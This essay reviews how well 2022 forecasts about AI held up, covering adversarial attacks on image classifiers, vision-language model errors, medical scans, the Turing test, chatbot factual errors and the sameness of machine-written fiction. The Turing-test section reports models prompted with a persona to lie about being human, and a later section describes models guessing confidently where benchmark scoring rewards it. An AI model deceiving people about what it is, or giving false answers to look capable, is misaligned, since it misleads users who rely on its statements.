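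According to the curves, accuracy under attack will rise slowly and level off near 90%, which is also about the paper's estimate for people. Reaching human performance at classifying small images of things like frogs and trucks would take roughly 10³⁰ FLOP, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best chips of the time. That is about a billion times the compute used for the paper's best classifier, which took a little over 10²¹ FLOP.

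This figure can be converted to a date by extrapolating computing power, as some forecasts of strong AI do. If researchers on this problem doubled their largest training run every year from 2024, their classifiers would match people in 2054. If the run grew by a factor of 2.6 a year, they would match people in 2046, and by a factor of five, in 2037. Only the slowest of these rates supports the view that classifiers in 2050 will still be worse than people at something very simple. But the calculation assumes that methods don't improve after 2024, and Bartoldson and colleagues present the figure mainly as a reason to look for better ones. They matched the previous record with 20% less computation just by choosing the size of the classifier and the data more carefully.

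People also level off at 90%. Three members of the research team looked at the 2,629 attacked pictures that had fooled the best classifier, and they judged far fewer of them correctly than of the same pictures before the attack. In 727 cases the attack had changed the picture so much that the old label no longer fitted, and sometimes a clear image of a different animal had appeared. Without these pictures, the classifier scores 79.5% and people score 96.5%. This part of the study is weak, because three colleagues are a small sample and the researchers assumed that people would get every picture right that the classifier did. The comparison also favours people, because nobody designed the attacks to fool them.

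Progress since then looks modest. Later in 2024, MeanSparse raised the record on CIFAR-10 from 73.7% to 75.3%. On full-size ImageNet images, where the test allows the attacker only half as large a change, MeanSparse reached 62%. Researchers were still looking for the cause of adversarial examples in March 2026, when *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) appeared. Steinhardt's forecasters had already been too optimistic about the CIFAR-10 record in 2022.

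A classifier that fails under attack doesn't always make a gross mistake. *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet* (2021) found that for some groups of categories, most wrong answers stayed within the group, so that an altered picture of one dog breed was labeled as another breed. But an attacker can aim for a grosser mistake, such as getting a dragonfly labeled as a bus, and will usually succeed against an undefended classifier. Slime Mold Time Mold probably weren't thinking of attacks, but their forecast is much stronger for altered pictures than for any others.

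### Models that take pictures and text

Since 2023 people have increasingly shown their pictures to general chatbots instead of specialised classifiers. The chatbots are less accurate on ImageNet. Volkov and colleagues found that GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released earlier in 2026 and has since replaced, scored 72.5% with the old labels and 77.6% with the corrected ones. The correction raised GPT-5.4's score by about five points and EVA-02's hardly at all, because GPT-5.4 had less chance to learn the errors in the old labels.

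GPT-5.4 scored 78%, and most of its mistakes are probably between similar things, though Volkov and colleagues don't report how many are gross. The model has to choose one of 1,000 oddly divided categories, and its developers didn't train it specially for that list. General models do better on some unusual pictures. GPT-5.4 lost 2 points on toys, drawings and other imitations of real objects, while EfficientNetV2 lost 10.

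These models can even correct people. In an earlier study by the same laboratory, trained annotators looked again at difficult pictures where GPT-4o's answers differed from theirs. About half the time, they either admitted they had been wrong or added its answer to theirs. In the other half, GPT-4o was wrong.

Gross mistakes now appear in other tasks, such as counting. In the 2025 study *Vision Language Models are Biased*, researchers altered pictures of familiar things, for example by adding a fourth stripe to the three-striped Adidas logo or an extra leg to an animal, and asked models to count the stripes or legs. The models averaged 17% correct across seven kinds of picture, and they tended to give the usual number. This resembles the older classifiers' reliance on backgrounds, since in both cases the model answers with what is normally found in such a picture.

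BabyVision, a test from January 2026, has 388 puzzles that need almost no language, such as following one line through a tangle or finding the shape that differs from the rest. Adults averaged 94.1%. Gemini 3 Pro Preview, the best model tested, scored 49.7%, below six-year-olds. Newer models may well have closed some of that gap, since scores on such tests have tended to rise quickly once developers focus on them. But a model that can name a dragonfly's species and still lose track of a line is making a mistake that no person would make. On a generous reading, this could count in the bloggers' favour, although they wrote about classifiers.

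### Medical scans

Medical image classifiers can work well but easily fail when conditions change. In a 2018 study, John Zech and colleagues trained a classifier to find pneumonia in chest X-rays from two American hospital systems. They scored it on how well it ranked sick patients above healthy ones, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. It scored 0.93 on new X-rays from those systems but 0.82 on X-rays from a third. Similar networks could identify almost perfectly which hospital an X-ray came from. Since one hospital had many more pneumonia patients than the other, a network could improve its score by identifying the hospital rather than signs of disease in the lungs.

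Breast screening is a more recent and more encouraging case. A Swedish trial with about 106,000 women compared the normal procedure, in which two radiologists read each scan, with one in which AI first sorted the scans by risk and a single radiologist read most of them. Screening with AI detected 29% more cancers and required 44% fewer readings by radiologists. According to the final results from January 2026, 1.55 cancers per 1,000 women appeared between screenings in the AI group, against 1.76 in the other. The scans were standardised, the question was always the same, and a radiologist looked at every scan. A classifier that occasionally gave an absurd answer could do well under those conditions, so the trial is better evidence that such systems are useful than that they never make gross mistakes.

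General models do worse on hard scans. On *Radiology's Last Exam*, a 2025 test of 50 difficult cases, radiologists scored 83%, trainees 45% and GPT-5 30%. Gemini 3 Pro scored 51% that November. Most doctors in training get these cases wrong, so a wrong answer is seldom a gross mistake. The improvement within a few months suggests that these figures are already out of date.

### Which versions of the forecast survive

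| Version | Late 2026 | For 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| The best classifiers often make gross mistakes on ordinary photographs | False | False |
| Typical classifiers often do so on ordinary photographs | False | Almost certainly false |
| The best classifiers are much worse than people on unusual photographs | False on ImageNet-A, unknown on newer pictures | Undecided, probably false |
| Many classifiers in use make gross mistakes on unusual photographs | Probably true | Undecided |
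| The best classifiers make a gross mistake now and then | True | Undecided, probably true |
| Slight alterations easily fool classifiers that people do not | True | Undecided |

The first row is settled for both today and 2050, because people will still be able to build what already exists. The second is nearly as certain, because typical classifiers are very unlikely to become worse than EfficientNetV2, which anyone can download for free.

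Slime Mold Time Mold are most likely to be right about the fourth row. People keep using old classifiers when they are small, free and good enough. ResNet-50 dates from 2015 and is still widely used, and a camera on a factory line may run the same software for fifteen years. If chips become so cheap that every doorbell contains something better than CoCa, the old classifiers will disappear well before 2050. Otherwise, many machines will still occasionally label a dragonfly as a manhole cover, though that would be weak evidence of what the best AI of 2050 can do.

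The outcome in the last row depends on a discovery or a great deal of computing power. Researchers have worked on adversarial examples since 2013 and have raised accuracy under attack on the simplest pictures to about 75%. With 24 years to go, either outcome is plausible. This is the only version for which anyone has measured a trend, and the trend gives dates from 2037 to 2054, on both sides of 2050.

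## What fluent chatbots show about the path to strong AI

Slime Mold Time Mold wrote that by 2050 we might have better image classifiers "and even decent chatbots". OpenAI released ChatGPT eleven months later, on 30 November 2022. Many people had long thought that a machine able to hold a conversation would be close to human intelligence, so the early arrival of chatbots may be evidence about when to expect strong AI.

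### What existed before ChatGPT

By January 2022, AI companies had nearly all the parts of ChatGPT. The transformer dates from 2017. OpenAI released GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, in 2019 and GPT-3, with 175 billion, in 2020. GPT-3 wrote far better text.

In January 2020 Google published a paper comparing its chatbot Meena with people and older chatbots. Raters marked whether each reply made sense and was specific to the conversation. People scored 86%, Meena 79% and the best older chatbots about 56%. Google also found that scores rose steadily as models got better at predicting the next word, and models were getting better at this every year. Google didn't release Meena to the public, but anyone could read the paper.

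GPT-3 was a poor chatbot because it had learned only to continue text. Given a question, it might answer it, or it might add three more questions as if it were completing a quiz sheet. OpenAI described its solution, InstructGPT, on 27 January 2022, less than four weeks after the forecast. Contractors first wrote good answers to thousands of requests, and the model learned to imitate them. The contractors then ranked several of the model's answers to the same request. OpenAI used the rankings to train a second network, which gives each answer a score *r* so that the chance of a person preferring answer A to answer B is

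1 / (1 + e^(−(*r*<sub>A</sub> − *r*<sub>B</sub>))).

Finally, OpenAI adjusted the language model to write answers that score highly. This took less than 2% of the computation used to train GPT-3. Yet contractors preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those from the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger.

This method wasn't new either. Researchers had used human ratings to train simulated robots in 2017 and to improve machine-written summaries in 2020. A forecaster who extended the trends of 2021 could therefore have expected decent chatbots within a few years, and Meena already was one by a generous definition. It was harder to foresee how inexpensively human ratings would improve chatbots and how many people would use them. But Slime Mold Time Mold's mistake on this point came from the trends they looked at, since Hoel also extended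 trends and expected machines to converse at a high level.

### The Turing test

In 1950 the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed a game to replace the question of whether machines can think, which he considered too vague to discuss. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, both trying to seem human, and has to decide which is which. Turing expected that in about fifty years an average judge would have no more than a 70% chance of choosing correctly after five minutes.

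Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran this game with 126 undergraduates and 158 people recruited online. In each round, a judge held two text conversations at once for five minutes, one with another participant and one with an AI system, then decided which one was human. A system's win rate is the share of rounds in which judges picked it as the human, so 50% means judges could not tell the difference.

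Jones and Bergen tested GPT-4.5 and LLaMa-3.1, a large model from Meta, each with two prompts. In the short prompt, they told the model only that it was in a Turing test and had to convince the judge that it was human. In the longer one, they also gave it the persona of an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. For comparison, they included ELIZA, a 1960s program that follows simple rules, such as turning a person's statement into a question.

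| System | Win rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1 with persona | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1, short prompt | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, short prompt | 36% |
| ELIZA | 23% |
| GPT-4o, short prompt | 21% |

When the models used the persona, judges chose GPT-4.5 as the human significantly more often than they chose the real person, while LLaMa-3.1's win rate was not significantly different from the 50% expected by chance. Turing's forecast required only a 30% win rate, which both models reached even without the persona, about 25 years later than he predicted.

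The judges mistook ELIZA, a bad chatbot, for a person only 23% of the time, so they weren't just guessing. But GPT-4o did no better than ELIZA, although it could write programs and translate between dozens of languages. The persona also doubled GPT-4.5's win rate without making the model more capable. The test evidently measures how well a system hides a chatbot's habits, such as being polite and knowing too much, and researchers had to tell the models how to hide them. The judges mostly made small talk, so the models had few chances to fail at anything difficult.

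An earlier experiment shows why the second conversation matters. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones, Rathi and colleagues, 2025), each judge talked to only one partner, either a person or a machine. Judges took GPT-4 for a human 54% of the time, compared with 67% for real people. A judge who can compare the two directly has a better chance of noticing the difference.

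### Longer tests and other languages

*The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) argues for conversations longer than five minutes, perhaps with voice and video, and cites evidence that judges do better with more time. It also mentions ten tests in which judges identified ChatGPT-4 nine times, but that is a very small sample, and the model is older than GPT-4.5. Jones and Bergen partly answered the objection to short conversations in a version of their study published in May 2026. Models also passed in 15-minute conversations, according to UC San Diego's *AI can seem more human than real humans*.

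*Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports a test in Finnish, which the researchers expected to be harder for a language model. In 36 games, judges finished with 17 correct answers, 16 wrong ones and 3 undecided. The model passed because the criterion, set in advance, was that judges do not do significantly better than chance. That criterion is easy to meet in a small study, and 36 games are too few to rule out judges who are right about 64% of the time and wrong 28% of the time. GPT-4.5's 73% is much stronger evidence, because a result that far above 50% would not have become a failure with more games unless the judges had started behaving differently.

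*Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap* (Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues, 2026) reports 72,191 short tests on six tasks that extend beyond conversation, including captioning pictures, associating words and guessing where people will look in an image. It found that the gap between people and AI is narrowing. Still, an AI that passes as human in a chat won't necessarily do so in other tasks.

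### Brooks's conversational agent

Brooks expected an agent that could converse fluently and keep track of long-term context to appear in laboratories no earlier than 2023 and to be in use by 2025. He thought deployment would be quick because millions of people already had a suitable device at home, such as an Amazon Echo. His timing was nearly right for fluent conversation but not for long-term context.

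Brooks had put the two abilities in one entry, as if they would arrive at the same time. In January 2026 he wrote that without language models the whole agent might have existed by then, though it would have spoken less well. Nobody can check this. He now thinks chatbots will need a separate memory for events, and probably a way to keep updating the model during use. On his account, fluency came early partly because developers found a way to build it without solving the problem of memory.

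Brooks also predicted that the press would stop treating the Turing test as a measure of progress, no earlier than 2022. By 2024 he thought this had happened, but that judgment may have been premature, since The Week published *AI has passed the Turing test* (Rao, 2026) in June 2026.

### The Kurzweil and Kapor bet

In 2002 Ray Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that a computer would pass the Turing test by the end of 2029. Kapor thought that human intelligence depends too much on having a body, emotions and a lifetime of experience for a machine to imitate it under questioning. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) puts the stake at $20,000, which goes to a charity the winner chooses.

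Their test is much harder than Jones and Bergen's. As Kurzweil (2002), in *A wager on the Turing test*, sets out the rules, three judges each interview one computer and three people by text message, for two hours apiece. That makes 24 hours of interviews in a single trial. The judges may not use AI to help them. To pass, the computer has to do two things:

- convince at least two of the three judges that it is human;
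- get a median ranking for humanness at least as high as that of two of the three people.

Even a perfect imitation would often fail the ranking. If the judges couldn't tell the candidates apart and ranked them at random, the computer would pass this part in only 9 trials out of 16, or 56%. The rules require at least three trials but don't specify how many the computer must pass. With three independent trials, a perfect imitation would have a 92% chance of passing at least one and an 18% chance of passing all three. A committee of three, with one member chosen by each man, is supposed to settle such details, and its choice could easily decide the bet. A machine that seemed more human to judges than real people did, as GPT-4.5 has, would have better odds.

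Kurzweil has been careful about saying that a computer has passed the Turing test. In 2014 the chatbot Eugene Goostman, which posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, fooled a third of the judges at an event in London. Kurzweil was unimpressed, and said he expected many dubious claims before a computer really passed.

The memory problem that spoiled Brooks's prediction probably won't help Kapor win. Two hours of typing comes to perhaps 10,000 words, and current models can process far more than that at once, so a model can refer back to anything the judge said earlier. A chatbot could win the bet for Kurzweil even if it forgot the judge the next day. Kapor has a better chance if judges use the two hours to ask for more than small talk, and someone who knows how chatbots fail finds a question that exposes the machine. No published test has come close to these conditions, so the results of 2025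 and 2026 don't settle the bet. I would be surprised if a serious attempt failed for lack of fluency.

### Whether critics moved the goalposts

Four scholars at UC San Diego argued in a 2026 comment in *Nature* that AGI has already arrived. They come from philosophy, linguistics, computer science and data science, and reached this view after a year of discussion, according to Erika Johnson of the university. They argue that we credit other people with general intelligence because of what they can do across many subjects, and that we should judge machines the same way. Current models converse, write programs and solve hard mathematical problems. The scholars think people who still deny that this is general intelligence are asking for something no individual person has, such as perfect reliability or mastery of every field.

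Whenever a machine has mastered something that people considered a sign of intelligence, many of them have decided that it wasn't one. After the chatbot Eugene Goostman, Gary Marcus proposed a harder test, in which a machine would watch any television programme and answer questions about it. Current models can answer many questions about videos, but few people treat this as proof of strong AI.

It can be reasonable to drop a test of general intelligence after a machine passes it. In 1979 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that a program able to beat anyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent, and might get bored of chess and prefer to talk about poetry. Deep Blue later beat Kasparov but could only play chess, which showed that chess was a bad test.

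The philosophers John Searle and Ned Block objected to the Turing test in 1980 and 1981, long before any machine was close to passing it. Block imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply to every possible conversation of a given length. It would pass the test by looking up its answers, and hardly anyone would call it intelligent. Such a machine is impossible to build, because a 100-word conversation from a vocabulary of 1,000 words can go in 10³⁰⁰ ways, and the observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Any real machine that passes has to produce replies it hasn't stored. Block's example therefore shows that behaviour doesn't logically prove intelligence, but it is little help in judging whether GPT-4.5 is intelligent.

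Skill at conversation has turned out to be a better sign of general ability than skill at chess. The training that made language models fluent also taught them to translate, summarise and program. But conversation is still a poor measure of how advanced a system is, since GPT-4o and ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s, were judged human at almost the same rate in a Turing test. Fluent models also still lack some abilities that adults have, such as lasting memory.

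Before 2022, sceptics could cite how badly machines talked as evidence that strong AI was generations away. Chatbots now talk fluently, so that evidence is gone. But they still lack other abilities that strong AI would need, so people who expected those abilities to come with good conversation were wrong too.

### Fluent and false

The Turing test allows players to lie, and a machine has to lie about being human to pass. GPT-4.5 won by, in effect, inventing a life as a young person. The test therefore can't show whether a system's statements are true.

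The same model can write fluently and still get facts wrong. When OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025, it reported the model's results on SimpleQA, a set of more than 4,000 short factual questions, each with one correct answer. The model answered 62.5% correctly and 37.1% wrongly, so it almost never declined to answer. OpenAI had picked questions that earlier models tended to get wrong, so the error rate on everyday questions is much lower. Still, a person who didn't know the answers would probably say so more often than once in 200 questions.

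Mistakes are common in ordinary use as well. In 2025 journalists at 22 public broadcasters checked about 3,000 answers that four popular AI assistants gave to questions about the news. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers and a major factual problem in 20%. They tested the free versions, and newer models may well do better.

One cause is the way developers score models. On most benchmarks, a correct answer earns one point, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing. A model that is 10% sure of an answer does better on average by guessing. Researchers at OpenAI proposed in September 2025 that benchmarks should subtract *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. If the model's chance of being right is *p*, answering then gains

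*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

points on average, which is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*. With *t* at 75%, a wrong answer costs three points, and a model should answer only if it is more than 75% sure.

The same researchers compared two of OpenAI's smaller models on SimpleQA. The older one, o4-mini, got 24% right and 75% wrong. A small version of GPT-5 got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined to answer the rest. The usual scoring, which counts only correct answers, puts o4-mini slightly ahead. Subtracting one point for each wrong answer gives o4-mini −51 per hundred questions and the newer model −4.

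The newer model had no more knowledge than the older one, but it made about a third as many false statements because it had learned not to answer some questions. Developers can remove many false statements with methods they already have, though Brooks may be right that lasting memory needs a new idea. But developers have a commercial reason to hesitate, since a chatbot that declined to answer half of its users' hard questions would seem much less impressive.

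## Whether machine-written fiction will stay formulaic

Slime Mold Time Mold's sentence about film scripts makes three claims: machines will write competent formulaic scripts, they will not write work that needs themes or meaning, and this will still be true in 2050. Machines could write good formulaic fiction in 2026 and good literature by 2035, so evidence for the first claim doesn't settle the other two.

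"Formulaic" can describe a single story that relies on stock phrases and predictable turns, or a large number of stories that are too much alike, even if each is good. Someone who enjoys a chatbot's story about a lonely lighthouse keeper can't tell that thousands of other people got nearly the same one. Researchers find weak stories by asking readers to judge them one at a time, or to choose between two without knowing who wrote them. To detect sameness, they collect many answers to the same request and measure how similar they are.

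### Judging one story at a time

Expert readers rated early chatbots' fiction poorly. In *Art or Artifice?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and colleagues (2023) took the plots of 12 stories by professional authors and had ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 each write a story for each plot. Eight people who write or teach fiction helped them devise 14 yes-or-no tests of creativity, and ten other experts applied these to the 48 stories. The professionals' stories passed 84.7% of the tests, Claude's passed 30% and ChatGPT's passed 9%.

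Two years later, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, got a very different result. They asked 28 writers from leading American postgraduate writing programmes to imitate 50 admired authors, including Han Kang and Salman Rushdie, in passages of up to 450 words. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro got the same instructions, with 20 samples of the author's work. The 28 writers, who never judged their own work, and 516 college-educated general readers compared the passages in pairs without knowing who had written them.

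The researchers also trained a separate copy of GPT-4o on the complete books of each of 30 living authors. They cut the books into short passages, had a model describe what happens in each one, and trained the copy to write each passage from its description. They left out the passages that the writers and models had to imitate. The process typically cost $81 per author.

| Readers | Question | Chose the AI passage, instructions only | Chose the AI passage, after training on the author |
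|---|---|---|---|
| Expert writers | Which is better written? | 27% | 58% |
| Expert writers | Which is closer to the author's style? | 29% | 74% |
| General readers | Which is better written? | 57% | 70% |
| General readers | Which is closer to the author's style? | 51% | 80% |

The study reports odds ratios, which look more dramatic. If readers choose the AI passage with probability *p*, the ratio it uses is

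(*p* / (1 − *p*))²

because it divides the odds of choosing the machine by the odds of choosing the person. An odds ratio of 1.87 for quality among the experts therefore means that they preferred the trained model 58% of the time, which is a modest lead. The percentages in the "instructions only" column come from working backwards from the published ratios.

The experts' change of mind is still remarkable, but the task was narrow. The writers and models all received a detailed description of what had to happen in the passage, so none of them had to think of a plot or decide what the story was about. Each trained model also wrote only one passage. The experiment shows that a machine can write a page or so of literary prose that experts admire, in another writer's voice.

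### Why experts and other readers disagree

Before the extra training, general readers slightly preferred the AI passages that experts rejected. Chakrabarty and colleagues cite in support a New York Times quiz in which 54% of more than 86,000 readers preferred the AI text.

*The AI-Fiction Paradox* (Elkins, 2026) describes an experiment by Brian Porter and Edouard Machery in which non-experts judged GPT-3.5's poems to be human-written more often than they did poems by famous poets. They also rated the machine's poems higher on several qualities, including rhythm and beauty. GPT-3.5 was already an old model when the study came out in 2024. Plain, regular verse is easier to enjoy on a first reading than a difficult poem, which may explain much of the result.

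Experts seem to dislike the habits of machine prose. In the 2025 experiment, they were much less likely to choose a passage if an AI-detection program rated it as machine-written, and clichés accounted for part of this effect. The rating made little difference to general readers' choices. Phrases that may seem fresh to someone who reads a few novels a year are familiar to someone who has read hundreds of student stories. Training the AI on one author's books removed most of these habits, and the share of AI passages that the detector caught fell from 97% to 3%.

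General readers also agreed with one another about quality only slightly more than if they had chosen at random. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.08 and the experts 0.41. The average of 57% therefore combines very different tastes. But the experts are not neutral judges of literature either, because they came from a few American programmes that may teach similar tastes. A Hollywood studio would also care more about what general readers like.

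### Longer stories and newer models

The best evidence on newer models suggests that their fiction has themes but explains them too much. In *StoryScope*, Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues (2026) had a model work out a writing prompt from each of 10,272 published short stories. Five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, then used the prompts to write stories averaging nearly 5,000 words. Another model answered 304 questions about each story, such as how openly it states its moral and how often it jumps in time.

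The mach⁠ine-written stories tended to spell out their themes and follow a single tidy plot that the main character resolved through their own choices. The human stories moved around more in time, left choices morally ambiguous and more often had a surprise that changed the meaning of earlier scenes. A program that used only such features and ignored style could separate human from machine stories with a score of about 93%, where 100% means no mistakes. Editing the machine stories to improve their style made almost no difference to the score.

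These differences don't necessarily make the machine stories worse, and some readers like a clear moral. The comparison also favours the human writers, because editors had chosen their stories for publication, while each model got one attempt from a short prompt. Still, the pattern matches writers' complaints. *Fabula* (2026), a paper about a writing tool developed with professional writers, lists clichés, a lack of subtext, and predictable, moralising endings among earlier complaints about machine drafts.

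Machine-written stories do much better under automatic grading. *EQ-Bench*, which uses a language model as the grader, gave the best models' stories 81 to 84 points and ranked stories from The New Yorker below them. *Spoiler Alert* (2026) calls it implausible that a model could surpass such stories in one attempt, and proposes measuring how early a story's ending becomes predictable. By that measure, the models' stories become predictable well before they end, while professional stories keep their tension until late. An unwelcome result is a weak reason to reject a benchmark, but there is independent evidence against this kind of grading. In the 2023 study by Chakrabarty and colleagues, the models' verdicts on creativity had almost no correlation with the experts'. Newer models may be better judges, but that needs to be checked against human judgments.

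Novels are harder for language models to write than short stories. Elkins, a literary scholar who has worked with language models since GPT-2, argues that a good plot twist has to be surprising when it happens and seem inevitable afterwards. In *Pride and Prejudice*, Darcy's letter shocks Elizabeth, but Austen has already planted signs that Wickham is evasive. A model that writes one word after another has to plant such signs before it has written the scene that needs them. Researchers at Anthropic found that a model plans ahead when it writes rhyming couplets, choosing possible rhymes before it starts the line. That planning covers only a line or two, while a novel requires it over hundreds of pages.

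This is a good argument against writing a novel in one pass, which few human novelists can do either. A model that outlines, drafts and then goes back to add the clues avoids the problem. Elkins accepts that outlines and revision can help, and says the same model produces very different novels depending on how people use it.

Developers are already working on stories as long as a substantial novel. *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking* (2026) tests GPT-5.6 Luna and a DeepSeek model on stories of up to 100,000 words and measures how consistent the stories are. Weaker models still struggle with much shorter stories. *How LLMs Build Fictional Worlds* (2026) called for four-chapter stories of under 10,000 words, and had to drop several models that stopped partway, repeated themselves or switched to another language.

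There seems to be no published experiment in which experts blindly compare whole machine-written novels with human ones, or full-length film scripts, which were the subject of the 2022 forecast. *From Personas to Plot* (2026) comes closest in length, with 100-page stories, but models did most of the grading, and people only checked whether the models' comments were reasonable. Short machine-written prose is already better than formulaic fiction needs to be, and a machine-written script as good as an average Hollywood one would not be surprising, but there is no direct evidence for it.

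### The same story many times

AI can improve individual stories while making them more alike. Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content*, had people write short stories online and let some of them get ideas from a language model. Readers found the stories with AI ideas more creative, better written and more enjoyable, especially when the writers were less creative to begin with. But those stories were also more similar to one another, so readers had less variety even though each writer had a good reason to accept the help.

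Models working alone repeat themselves as well. *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies* (2026) summarises a 2025 study which found that plot elements recur when a model writes again from the same prompt, while people rarely reinvent each other's plots. Elkins mentions another study, in which one model wrote 11,800 stories set in different countries. In most of them, someone lives in or returns to a small town and solves a minor problem by reviving a tradition and organising a community event.

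Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, looked for the same effect across companies. They gave 100 open-ended requests to more than 70 models and collected 50 answers to each request from every model. A program turned each answer into a list of numbers, giving similar lists to texts with similar content. When these lists are compared, identical texts score 1 and unrelated texts score near 0. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between one model's answers to the same request was above 0.8. Answers from different models were almost as similar, at 0.71 to 0.82 on average. When asked for a metaphor about time, most models compared it to a river.

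Two answers can have a similarity score above 0.8 even when they express different ideas. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs typically scored 0.70 to 0.72, because both answers were about time and had a similar form, and 20% to 32% of the pairs scored above 0.8. Jiang and colleagues' pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the sameness is real, but less than their original comparison with unrelated texts suggests.

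Counts of ideas are easier to interpret. Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 metaphors about time from 15 newer models and had another model label what each answer compared time to. Of the 617 answers that stuck to one metaphor, 85% compared time to a river, so two picked at random would both use a river roughly 72% of the time (0.85²).

Nobody knows how much more varied people's answers would be. "Time is a river" is one of the oldest metaphors, and people might also choose it very often if a stranger asked them for one. Schaeffer and colleagues paid people online for answers but didn't use them because they suspected that most came from language models. Until someone collects a reliable human sample, the claim that models are less varied than people is much better supported for plots than for short answers like these.

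### Where the sameness comes from

Next-word prediction need not make a model overuse common metaphors, though it is the most obvious explanation for formulaic fiction because it teaches a model which continuations are common. A model that learned perfectly would produce common and rare metaphors in the same proportions as its training texts. If 40% of those texts compared time to a river, so would 40% of its answers. A chatbot built on such a model would still be less varied than a crowd of writers in one way, because a writer with odd tastes has them in every story, while everyone who uses the chatbot draws from the same mixture.

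Training on human ratings can make the mixture much narrower. In a common version, developers reward answers that people rate highly but penalise the model for moving too far from its original behaviour. In theory, the share of each answer after training is proportional to

(original share) × e^(*r*/*β*)

where *r* is the answer's score and *β* is the strength of the penalty. Suppose raters prefer a river to any other metaphor 60% of the time, which is a mild preference, and *β* is 0.2. Training then multiplies the odds of a river by 1.5⁵, or about 7.6, and its share rises from 40% to 84%. The numbers are invented, but they show how a small average preference can become an answer that nearly everyone gets. Raters don't have to dislike variety for this to happen. They see one or two answers at a time, so they can't notice that the model gives the same answer to everyone.

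Elkins lists several possible causes, including training on ratings, safety training and companies' wish for inoffensive products, and warns that existing studies don't separate them. Her early experiments with older models produced stranger writing, including a character who invited people to smoke weed, but they also used different settings and prompts. Jiang and colleagues suggest that models from different companies may resemble each other because the companies use similar training data or text written by other models.

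Narrow prompts are another cause. Many studies use a single plain sentence to ask for a story, with nothing to steer the model away from obvious ideas. When Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet known for startling images, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers they could classify, but the number of different ideas didn't rise significantly. Elkins cites a study in which expert prompts changed which conventions a model used but didn't reliably make its plots seem more varied.

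The experiment with trained copies of GPT-4o is the best evidence that a model can predict one word after another and still write good prose. The copies worked that way, and the experts came to prefer their writing after some additional training on an author's books. The experiment is weaker evidence that a model's stories can differ from one another, because a model that has learned to write like one author may well write like her every time.

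### Prizes and publishers

Several scandals in 2026 seemed to show that machines could already win literary prizes. The Commonwealth Short Story Prize had 7,806 entries that year, according to The Free Press' *Did AI Write This Prizewinning Story?* (2026). Critics accused one of the five regional winners, Jamir Nazir of Trinidad and Tobago, of using AI after the detection program Pangram classified his story as entirely machine-written. He denied it. Sigrid Rausing, publisher of *Granta*, the magazine that printed the story, said "perhaps we never will know", according to ABP Live's *The Story That May Have Been Written By ChatGPT* (2026). In June the prize's organisers said they were satisfied that he had not used AI, and he won the overall prize, according to Scroll.in's *Jamir Nazir wins 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize* (2026).

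Pangram also classified the story that won the Caine Prize for African Writing, by the Zimbabwean author Simbarashe Kundizeza, as machine-written. iAfrica's *Caine Prize Clears Zimbabwean Winner of AI Allegations After Forensic Review* (2026) reports that the organisers interviewed him, had an independent investigator examine the digital records of his drafts, and concluded that he had written the story himself. Some African writers complained that such accusations fall systematically on black authors, according to allAfrica's *Un auteur zimbabwéen primé et à son tour accusé* (2026). Drafts are much better evidence than a detector's result, because a detector examines only the finished text and can't rule out that a person happens to write like a machine.

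Neither case is good evidence that a machine has won a major prize. Publishers face the same uncertainty. In spring 2026 Hachette withdrew the horror novel *Shy Girl* after Pangram estimated that 78% of it was machine-written. Russell and colleagues also report that Pangram flagged nearly 20% of a sample of 14,000 self-published novels on Amazon as largely machine-written. If that is roughly right, many people are selling machine-written novels, though none of these novels is known to have been a New York Times bestseller.

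We learn more from prizes that allow AI, because the writers say how they used it. James Yu, who keeps a list of such cases in *Award-Winning AI Literature*, reports that organisers of Japan's Hoshi Award counted 491 of 2,107 entries in 2026 as partly made with AI. Three of the four winners in the general category had used it. One apparently used it only to name a fictional disease. Another, Rino Takinouchi, started from text by ChatGPT, then corrected its logic, rewrote dated phrases and changed the ending. Yu's list also includes a book of poems by GPT-2, a 2019 language model. The book won a Slovak prize for the year's best poetry book in 2021, before Slime Mold Time Mold made their forecast. Two people had trained the model on Slovak literature, chosen the poems and lightly edited them. In these cases, people made good work with AI, but nobody can say exactly how much the AI contributed.

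### Whether meaning needs an author

Many people would say that a machine can't write meaningful fiction, however good its sentences are, because it has nothing to express. Kundizeza's story is about a boy whose family falls on hard times, and he says he drew on his own life in Zimbabwe around 2002, when the country's economic troubles began. On this view, the story means something because he lived through that time and chose his words to tell other people about it, while a language model has no experience of poverty or childhood to draw on.

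The literary theorists Steven Knapp and Walter Benn Michaels defended a strict version of this argument in 1982. They imagined someone on a beach who finds a verse by Wordsworth in the sand and then sees a wave leave the next verse below it. They argued that if the sea made the marks by accident, the marks only look like words. A text that nobody intended would then have no meaning, even if it matched a great poem letter for letter.

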